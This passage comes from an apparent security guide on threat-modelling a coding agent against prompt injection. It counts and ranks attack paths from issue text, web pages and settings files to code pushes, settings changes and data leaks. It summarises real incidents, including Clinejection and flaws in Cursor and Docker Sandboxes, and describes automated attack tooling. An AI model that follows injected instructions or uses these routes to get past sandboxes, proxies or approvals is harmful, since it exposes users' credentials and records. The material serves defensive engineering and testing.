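For the booking company's original set-up, this gives 7 × 3 × 6 = 126 disclosure paths and 7 × 4 = 28 integrity paths. These are upper limits, because some combinations won't work. For example, a link in a chat message can carry a password but not a whole repository.

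The team then considers three changes, one after another:

| Change | Channels | Assets | Outbound paths | Disclosure paths | Actions | Integrity paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 | 4 | 28 |
| Limit the token and mounted files to the public repository | 7 | 2 | 6 | 84 | 4 | 28 |
| Remove the mailbox connector | 6 | 1 | 5 | 30 | 3 | 18 |
| Move credentials out of the agent's reach | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 18 |

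Mounted files are the folders that the agent's environment can open. Limiting these folders and the token removes the private source code from the list of assets. It doesn't affect integrity paths, because the agent can still do everything it could do before.

Removing the mailbox connector has the largest effect because the mailbox is on all the lists. Strangers can write to it, it contains private data, the agent can send email from it, and sending email is also one of the four actions. Turning off only the permission to send would be less disruptive but would leave 7 × 2 × 5 = 70 disclosure paths and 21 integrity paths.

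Once the agent can't reach the credentials, it has no private asset left to disclose. It still has to push its work, so a separate program holds the developer's login and pushes on the agent's behalf. The agent can also still post comments through that program and change its own settings. Each of the six inbound channels can lead to any of these three actions, which leaves 18 integrity paths.

### What the counts leave out

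The number of paths depends on how finely the team divides its lists. For example, the row for the third-party MCP server covers three groups of authors. If the team gave each group its own row, the original set-up would have nine channels and 162 disclosure paths, but the agent would be no less safe. A company can therefore compare the totals for two versions of its own set-up, but it can't compare its total with another company's.

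The order of the changes also affects how useful each one looks. Removing the mailbox connector eliminates 66 disclosure paths if the company does it first, but only 54 if it has already limited the token.

The paths are not independent either. At the stage with 30 disclosure paths, all of them lead to the same credentials, and an attacker needs only one that works. Closing four of the five outbound paths would remove 24 of the 30 disclosure paths, but an attacker who could use the fifth could still get the credentials. By contrast, a model that refuses an instruction from the issue tracker blocks every path that starts with that instruction.

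The zero in the table can be especially misleading, because an agent may be able to use a credential that it can't see. Suppose the program that holds the developer's login adds it to any request for the code-hosting service. The agent never sees the login, but it can request files from all 12 repositories. The private source code is then an asset again, which restores 6 × 1 × 5 = 30 disclosure paths. McKerchar describes a worse case, in which the agent chooses the address and the program adds the credential to every request it receives. An injection could then direct a request to the attacker's server and reveal the credential itself.

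An integrity path can also lead to a disclosure elsewhere. Dehghantanha separates attackers' goals into enablers, such as gaining more privileges or a lasting foothold, and outcomes, such as stealing data or money. At the booking company, pushing code is an enabler, because an attacker who controls a build can use it to reach the live servers and patients' records. Those records were not among the three assets because the agent never had access to them, so the company could lose them even if it counted zero disclosure paths.

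### Ranking by damage and effort

To decide which paths matter most, the team has to estimate damage. OpenAI offers three terms that make this easier:

- The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, every action it can take and every destination it can reach.
- The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after the enforced controls have done their work.
- The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome that the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

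The team's lists describe the reachable surface, which differs from the blast radius. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customers' cases and drafts replies. If a person has to approve each reply, the agent's blast radius shrinks but its reachable surface stays the same. The agent will still have read sensitive records, though, and those records could leave by another path that doesn't require approval.

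The maximum completed effect is the most useful of the three for ranking, because it marks where the team can stop following a path. In another of OpenAI's examples, a coding agent reads text in a repository with instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The agent can propose the change but can't merge it, so the path ends at a bad proposal. At the booking company, a developer also reviews every change, but the build starts before that review, as soon as the agent pushes a branch. A hostile comment can therefore affect the live servers without any independent decision along the way.

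Damage also depends on whether the company can undo the effect. OpenAI suggests asking which outcomes are irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect. The theft of patient records is probably all four, whereas the company can delete a misleading comment in a minute.

An attacker has to get text into the channel and then get the agent to act on it. The second step can be much harder. Willison reports that Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to extract a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison still advises against relying on the model's resistance where an injection could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might have succeeded. An attacker who plants a hook in a settings file doesn't have to persuade the agent, because the harness runs the hook.

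The team can now rank the 18 integrity paths that remain after the three changes, first by damage and then by effort. It assumes that no automated job starts when someone posts a comment:

| Rank | Paths | What the attacker needs | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue text to pushing code (1 path) | A free account and a successful injection | Control of the live servers and access to patients' records |
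| 2 | Issue text to changing settings (1 path) | A free account and a successful injection | An attacker's command or server in every later session |
| 3 | Repository, instruction and settings files to either action (4 paths) | A pull request, and a developer who opens its branch with the agent | The same effects |
| 4 | Web pages to either action (2 paths) | A page that the agent visits, and a successful injection | The same effects |
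| 5 | Packages and the MCP server to either action (4 paths) | Control of a maintainer's account or the firm's server | The same effects |
| 6 | Any of the six channels to posting comments (6 paths) | At least a free account | A false or malicious comment under the developer's name |

The order is a judgment, and a team whose developers often use the agent to review outsiders' branches could reasonably put the third row first. The sixth row is the easiest to place, because even a successful attack would do little damage.

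Changing settings ranks high partly because it can undo the earlier changes. If only a setting that the agent can edit keeps it from the developer's credentials, an injection could remove that setting and restore the disclosure paths in the next session.

Suppose the company has time for only one more change this week. Stopping the agent from posting comments would reduce the number of integrity paths from 18 to 12. Withholding the deployment key from builds of unreviewed branches would leave the number at 18, because the agent could still push code. Going by the count alone, the company should block comments.

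The ranking reverses that order, because the six paths removed by blocking comments are all in the bottom row, and the live servers would be just as exposed without them. Withholding the key removes no paths but makes the worst one much less damaging. An attacker could still run commands on the build machine and publish a bad branch, but the branch would have to pass a developer's review before it could affect the live servers or the code that dental practices install.

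A real case supports giving so much weight to a single path. Cline, a coding-agent company, let Claude Code sort its public issues. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) summarises an attack chain, described by Adnan Khan, that formed an integrity path from an issue's title to Cline's production releases. An attacker who completed the chain could reach everyone who installs Cline's software without first stealing any user data.

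The ranking has to be redone after each change. Once the key is withheld, the path from issue text to the agent's own settings moves to the top of the booking company's list.

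## Choosing controls and testing that they hold

The most serious path left at the booking company runs from issue text to the agent's settings. The team can block it by keeping strangers' text away from the agent or by stopping the agent from changing its settings. A disclosure path can be blocked at the inbound channel, the agent's access to the private asset, or the outbound path. Blocking any one of them is enough, so the choice depends mostly on how much useful work each block would prevent.

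### Where to cut each path

| Path | Cost of removing the channel | Cost of removing the access | Cost of closing the exit or blocking the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text → private code → public comment | The agent can't fix reported bugs | Almost none, because the task concerns the public repository | A developer has to post replies |
| Email → customers' messages → web request | The agent loses background that it rarely needs | The same, because the mailbox is both the channel and the asset | The agent can't look up documentation |
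| Web page → credentials → shell command | The agent works without current documentation | Someone has to set up a separate program to hold the credentials | The agent can't download new packages |
| Issue text → agent's settings | The agent can't fix reported bugs | No private asset involved | Developers change settings by hand |
| Issue text → pushed code | The agent can't fix reported bugs | No private asset involved | A developer has to push every branch |

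In the first three rows, removing the access is the best choice because the booking company's agent fixes public code and needs hardly any private material. Willison's general advice is to close the exit instead, which suits a personal assistant because its usefulness depends largely on reading private material. If the company used an agent to summarise the support mailbox, it would have to leave the access in place and close the exits.

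Making the settings read-only for the agent removes six of the 18 integrity paths and adds a minute whenever developers want to change a setting. But the rule has to cover every file that a program outside the agent's sandbox will later act on. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, which summarises a post by Docker, gives an example from Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines. By default, the agent works on the live project folder, so it can change Git hooks and build scripts that later run on the developer's own machine. Changed hooks don't appear in the edits Git shows a reviewer. Docker offers an option to give the agent its own copy of the project instead.

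The agent must be able to push code because pushing a branch is part of its task, but the team can limit what it can push and where. The program that holds the developer's login could accept only new branches in the public repository and reject any that change settings or build files. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. A check here would apply regardless of what led the agent to attempt the push.

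### Limits that don't depend on the model

A firewall that blocks an address still blocks it when the agent is hijacked. Other controls, such as an instruction in the system prompt, a filter for hostile text, or a second model that reviews the agent's actions, depend on judgement. OpenAI calls these advisory checks and says they should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

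Advisory checks are still useful because they reduce the number of attacks that reach the enforced limits. They may also be the only automatic defence when an attack uses an action that the task needs, such as pushing a branch that contains a subtle back door. But the team shouldn't cross a path off its list just because a filter usually catches the attack.

Enforced limits can also fail if they forbid the wrong things. Bouras and colleagues' experiment on coding agents included a conventional deny list that blocked access to sensitive files and obviously destructive commands. The injected action succeeded in 46 of 75 runs, compared with 47 when there were no restrictions, because the injected instructions were for ordinary actions within the project. An allow list of what the task needs is harder to write than a list of familiar dangers, but it blocks much more.

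OpenAI warns that if strict controls make legitimate work difficult, people will switch to tools that nobody supervises. It suggests telling operators which control blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception.

### What approval can and cannot catch

A human reviewer can catch a request that is rare, visible and clearly out of place, such as a request to run a pipeline in another project during a code review. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because the reviewer can tell very little from the name of a familiar service.

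Approval fails when the prompt doesn't show what will happen. @IT describes a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, that Pillar Security disclosed in January 2026. Hostile text could lead the agent to change a setting that other programs read when they start. Cursor treated the command that made this change as trusted and ran it without showing it to the developer. When the developer then approved a harmless-looking Git command, the changed setting caused it to run the attacker's program. Pillar found that the attack worked even when the list of pre-approved commands was empty. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3 and now describes the list as a best-effort measure.

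Steps that are each acceptable can also do harm in combination. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may read a secret in one step and send it out in a later one, with permission for both. If the second step is refused, the agent has still read the secret.

Odersky and colleagues also cite fatigue as a reason that people tend to ignore these prompts. Pixee's *The Sandbox Leaked and the Human Waved It Through* (2026), a security vendor's briefing, mentions a 40,000-run study in which people approved a third of malicious commands, a much lower share than in Anthropic's August 2026 test. The briefing gives little detail about the study, so it is hard to say why the two rates differ so much. Even a third is too high for an action that could expose patients' records.

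The booking company should therefore ask developers to approve only a few decisions that they can examine properly, such as merging a branch or publishing a release. Enforced limits can cover the dozens of small decisions in between.

### GitHub's architecture for agentic workflows

In GitHub's automation service, every program in a job normally shares the same access. In March 2026, GitHub's *Under the hood* set out a design for Agentic Workflows that keeps the programs apart. The design assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and that it will misuse channels it is allowed to use. GitHub's *Security Architecture* adds further details. A run works roughly like this:

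1. A filter removes text from people the project doesn't trust. For public repositories, it lets through only content from owners, members and collaborators by default, though a trusted reviewer can approve other items with a label.
2. The agent starts in an isolated container with read-only access to GitHub.
3. A firewall sends the agent's web traffic through a proxy that allows only listed domains.
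4. A separate proxy holds the key to the model provider, and a gateway holds the credentials for MCP servers. The agent sends requests through them without seeing the secrets.
5. When the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, the harness stores the proposal in a buffer.
6. After the agent has finished, ordinary software checks the buffer. It allows only certain kinds of write, limits their number (to three pull requests, for example) and removes unwanted content such as web addresses. A second AI agent looks for leaked secrets and malicious code, and can stop the whole run.
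7. Separate jobs, each with a narrow permission to write, publish whatever has passed.

The firewall, the model proxy and the gateway each keep a log, and GitHub also records sensitive actions inside the container, such as reading environment variables.

| Part | What it cuts | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on authors | Strangers' issues and comments as inbound channels | Web pages, packages, and text that a trusted author pasted in |
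| Container | Access to other programs and to files outside the mounted folders | Anything in the mounted folders |
| Firewall | Outbound requests to unlisted domains | Data sent to a listed domain |
| Model proxy and MCP gateway | Theft of the credentials they hold | Misuse of those credentials during the run |
| Buffered writes | Direct changes to the repository | A harmful change of a permitted kind |
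| Logs | Nothing | Everything, although investigators can reconstruct it later |

The filter on authors reduces the agent's usefulness more than any other part. With the default setting, the booking company's agent wouldn't see a customer's bug report until someone at the company had labelled it. Labelling would take a few seconds per issue and ensure that a person at least glanced at the text first. A reviewer might still miss a hidden comment, so the other parts remain necessary.

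GitHub also had to compromise on the container. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and other tools from the host machine, so GitHub exposes much of the host's file system to them, mostly read-only. One mode lets the agent read and write the user's home folder. That folder probably contains little of value on a temporary machine in GitHub's cloud, but on a developer's laptop it contains SSH keys and saved logins, so the booking company shouldn't copy this part of the design.

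The second AI agent is an advisory check. It uses the same model as the agent it reviews, with a different prompt, so text that fools one may well fool the other. Requiring its approval before the run can continue is a sensible default, but that approval doesn't prove the output is safe.

### Why a broad token defeats the design

GitHub acknowledges that the checks on buffered writes don't protect against permissions that someone allocated wrongly when creating a token. GitLost, in which an agent posted a private README in a public comment, shows how this can happen. Suppose that an agent in this architecture has a token that reads every repository in an organisation, and that hostile text asks it to do the same thing:

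- The container makes no difference, because the private file arrives through an approved GitHub tool.
- The gateway keeps the token secret but uses it to fetch the file.
- The firewall sees traffic only to permitted destinations.
- The buffer contains one comment, which is a permitted kind of write and within the limit. The file contains no password, so a search for secrets finds nothing.

The second AI agent might notice the problem, but the data still leaks even though every enforced control has worked correctly. A token limited to the public repository would prevent the gateway from fetching the private file. In March, GitHub said it planned to add rules based on whether data comes from a public or private source. Such rules could catch this kind of leak, but a narrow token is simpler and available now.

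### Authority stored outside the conversation

In CapScope, the system that Bouras and colleagues built, the harness stores each permission outside the model's context, as a pair:

c = (e, φ)

Here e is a kind of effect (reading, writing or executing) and φ is a test that the details of a tool call must pass. For example, one permission might allow writing to any file whose path lies inside the `src` folder. A call goes ahead only if the agent holds a permission with the right effect and the call passes that permission's test.

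When one agent delegates work to another, the harness can only narrow these permissions. A new permission (e, φ′) is valid if every call that passes φ′ would also have passed φ. The sub-agent that runs the tests can therefore be allowed to read and execute them but not edit the source code, while the sub-agent that writes the fix can edit it. In the attack where a doctored test prints a false note about a signing key, the note reaches the sub-agent that runs the tests, which has no permission to change the key.

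The model still proposed the injected action in 34 of CapScope's 75 runs, so the low success rate of injections came mostly from blocking calls. All three successful injections came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues attribute the remaining risk to permissions wider than a step needs and injected text that influences how an agent delegates its work.

The main drawback was slower runs, which averaged 316 seconds, compared with 145 without restrictions, partly because the model often kept retrying blocked actions. Seven repairs failed, but only two of them because the harness had left out a permission they needed. The experiment used one model and five small Python projects, so it isn't clear how often the harness would leave out needed permissions in larger projects.

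CapScope restricts reading only through the dedicated file-reading tool, so ordinary shell search commands can still search files outside the permitted set. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend adding a sandbox.

### A stage with no network

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that can divide a task into stages with different permissions. The stage that reads untrusted content has no network access, and the stage with network access never receives that content directly. The Linux kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders a stage may read. A small supervising program handles decisions that depend on what happens during the run, such as which server a program tries to contact.

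At the booking company, one stage could read the issue thread and identify which library the bug concerns, and a second stage could look up that library's documentation. If the thread contained a request to send data to an outside address, the first stage could not send it.

The separation works only if the team controls what passes between the stages. Wang and Zheng note that their sandbox limits what each stage can do but not what it passes on, so a hijacked first stage could put a hostile instruction in its summary. The booking company could reduce this risk by accepting only a library name and a version number from the first stage, and checking both against the project's list of packages. That would make the agent less flexible, since the first stage couldn't pass on an unusual error message for the second to look up.

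Sandlock can also withdraw network access partway through a task. Installing packages needs the network, but running the tests afterwards usually doesn't, so the supervising program can remove access when the tests start.

The evaluation is more limited than Bouras and colleagues' because it didn't include any prompt injections. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, and in each one the sandbox allowed or blocked an action as its rules required. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command, which is negligible for a coding agent. This is decent evidence that the sandbox works as designed and is fast enough to use, but it doesn't show that developers will divide their tasks sensibly.

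Neither design tracks private data once an agent has permission to use it. Odersky and colleagues try to track it with a programming language. The agent writes its actions as code, and a compiler rejects the code if it could send classified data anywhere. This could stop a permitted read from leading to a leak, but someone has to label the data and build the tools in a form the compiler can check.

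### Testing the whole path

The earlier checks with marker words showed which channels bring text in and which paths let data out. The next test joins them:

1. Make a copy of the deployment with the same model, harness and settings but no real secrets.
2. Place a different dummy secret in each private asset, including assets that the agent should no longer be able to reach.
3. Plant a marked instruction in one inbound channel. It should ask for something harmless that the task doesn't require, such as creating an empty file with a unique name or adding a dummy secret to an address on the company's own server.
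4. Give the agent an ordinary task and let it finish.
5. Check every outbound path and every action that changes something. This includes web and name-server logs, comments, branches, chat messages and the contents of settings files.
6. Record whether the agent ignored the instruction, attempted it and hit a control, or completed it.
7. Restore the copy and repeat the test, first with new wording and then with the next channel.

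Planting instructions in one channel at a time is slower than using them all at once, but several odd instructions in one session might make the model more likely to refuse them. Each asset has a different dummy secret, so the team can tell which one leaked. An agent may encode a secret before sending it, and a search for the secret could miss it, so the team should also investigate any outbound request that it can't explain.

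The team should also test the enforced limits directly, because a run in which the model ignores every malicious instruction doesn't show whether the firewall works. A developer can assume the model has obeyed the attacker and run each forbidden action from the agent's shell, under the agent's account. A few direct attempts are more informative than a hundred runs in which the model may never try the action. OpenAI also recommends testing combinations of tools, because a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass limits on the other tools.

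Direct tests have to cover every route. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50674 · Docker · Docker Sandboxes* (2026) describes a flaw in which Docker's list of permitted sites applied to web traffic but not to name lookups, which can also carry data out. A team that watched only web traffic would have concluded that the restriction worked.

### How many clean runs are enough?

A model may resist an instruction nine times and follow it the tenth. If the true success rate of an attack is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with n clean runs, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

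p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 60 clean runs, this comes to about 5%. A team that wants to claim a lower rate needs many more:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| Success rate below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

If exactly one attack succeeds, the team needs 93 runs in total, instead of 59, to claim a success rate below 5%.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. CapScope had no successful injections in 15 runs on each of four channels, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18% per channel. Pooling all 60 runs lowers that limit to about 5%, but pooling is valid only if the channels are similar enough.

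At five minutes a run, testing six channels to the 5% level would take about 30 hours of computer time, and testing them to the 1% level would take about 150 hours. A small company could run the 5% tests over a weekend, and would then probably do better to put the rest of its effort into enforced limits.

Clean runs, however many, are evidence only about the attacks the team tried. The 720 clean runs in the earlier test of Claude Code's safety check would put the attack success rate below about 0.4%, yet Rehberger's attack on the same product usually worked. The formula's bound didn't cover the new attack because it wasn't drawn from the same set as the attacks tested.

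A test is more realistic if the team revises failed attacks and tries again, and a team that gives up after one wording will underestimate the risk. In *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker succeeded on 48.0% of a standard set of agent tasks at first, and on 79.2% after up to 50 rounds in which it could see why earlier attempts had failed. The agent under attack used GPT-4.1, an old model, so the rates themselves probably don't apply to current models.

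### Finding paths in source code

Liang and colleagues built their system mainly to find attack paths that nobody has pointed out to it. One part analyses an agent's source code and traces routes from data an attacker can control to sensitive operations, such as running a command. Another part tries to exploit each route on an isolated copy of the agent, and a separate program checks whether the attempt succeeded.

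They tested the system on 72 known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source agent projects:

| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Finding the known path in the source code | 71.8% |
| Exploiting a vulnerability after receiving a description of it | 88.0% |
| Finding and exploiting it without a description | 59.3% |
| Codex, finding and exploiting it without a description | 38.4% |
| Codex, with a matching token budget | 46.3% |

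Finding the path seems to be the harder part. In the first run, the system failed on 29 vulnerabilities, and in 20 of those it hadn't identified the path. Both systems used GPT-5.1-Codex, so newer models would probably do better.

The system also reports paths that don't exist. Liang and colleagues checked all five of its candidates for the OpenHands project. Two were real vulnerabilities within the scope of the test, one was a real security problem outside it, and two were false alarms. Five candidates from one project are too few to estimate a general false-alarm rate, but they suggest that someone has to check each report. Across all the projects, the system found eight vulnerabilities that weren't among the 72.

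A company could use a tool like this on an open-source harness or MCP server before installing it. A clean result would be only mild reassurance, since the system missed about four in ten known vulnerabilities. The result would also not cover the company's own setup, such as who can write to a mailbox or how much a token can read.

### What should trigger a new review

Test results apply to the deployment as it was on the day of the test. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that was read-only when a company approved it, but can write data after an update. OpenAI recommends keeping the new ability switched off until someone has reviewed it.

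The flaw that Docker patched in Docker Sandboxes on 30 November 2026 is an example of what can go wrong when a component changes after approval. Docker Sandboxes has a design similar to GitHub's: the agent runs in isolation, and a proxy outside adds credentials to its requests. Developers can install third-party kits, which package an agent with its guardrails (Help Net Security, *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails*, 2026).

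When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which domains could receive each credential. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, later runs checked only whether the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub, and not where the request was going. An updated kit could name the attacker's server as the destination, and the proxy would send the real key there without new approval from the developer. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* disclosed the flaw, which affected 13 services.

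The agent never had to see the key or escape from its sandbox. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the logs didn't record the proxy adding a key to the request, so the theft would have looked like ordinary permitted traffic.

Docker rated the flaw as medium severity, 5.6 out of 10. According to Docker's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), the developer must have already approved the service and must then launch the changed kit. These conditions don't seem hard to meet, since people routinely run updated software. But PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test credential and that the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations and treats a credential without an approved destination as missing.

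The booking company can decide in advance which changes require a review and how much of the work to repeat:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new tool or MCP server | All three lists, and every path that combines the new tool with existing ones |
| A wider token or a new login | What each credential opens, and the ranking of every path that reaches it |
| An update to a plugin, kit or connector | Its files, tool descriptions, permissions and destinations |
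| A new model | The repeated runs, because resistance to injections may have changed |
| A new version of the harness or sandbox | The direct tests of enforced limits |
| Less supervision, such as sessions that start automatically | Every path on which the team had relied on a person |

After most changes, the team needs to repeat only some of the tests. For example, a new model doesn't change what the firewall blocks, so the firewall tests don't need repeating. Automatic updates are harder to handle because nobody decides to make them. The team can turn them off for plugins and kits, or save a fingerprint of each file and start a review when one changes. Turning updates off also delays security fixes, so someone has to check for those.

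### Is the threat model complete?

No threat model can include every attack, but a team can check whether it has done the work that would reveal the likely ones. Each row below needs evidence that a colleague could inspect:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does it describe one real deployment? | The task, session, machine, assets and operator of each part match what the developers actually run |
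| Does it include every inbound channel? | Every marker word in the transcript came through a listed channel, and each channel has a named group of authors |
| Does it include every file that changes the agent's behaviour? | Someone has tried to edit each one through the agent, including by shell |
| Does it include every outbound path? | Every destination in a week of traffic has a row, and so does every name lookup |
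| Does it follow permissions to the end? | The last round of the credential search found nothing new |
| Does it join the lists? | Each path, including those across sessions, has a cut or the name of the person who accepted the risk |
| Would the serious cuts hold if the model obeyed the attacker? | Someone attempted each forbidden action directly, and a control blocked it |
| Do the claims about the model match the tests? | The record gives the model version, the wordings, the number of runs and the number of successes |
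| Will anyone notice when it becomes outdated? | Each trigger for a review has an owner |
| Can the company stop an attack? | Someone has practised stopping the agent and revoking its credentials |

If the team can't provide the evidence for a row, it should count the answer as no. The booking company would probably fail the last row at first. Its developers can close the agent's window in a second, but OpenAI points out that stopping a task may leave its tokens valid, and that revoking a token doesn't stop work already under way. Before the next session, a developer should practise stopping a task and revoking its token, using a test token, then try the token to confirm that it no longer works.
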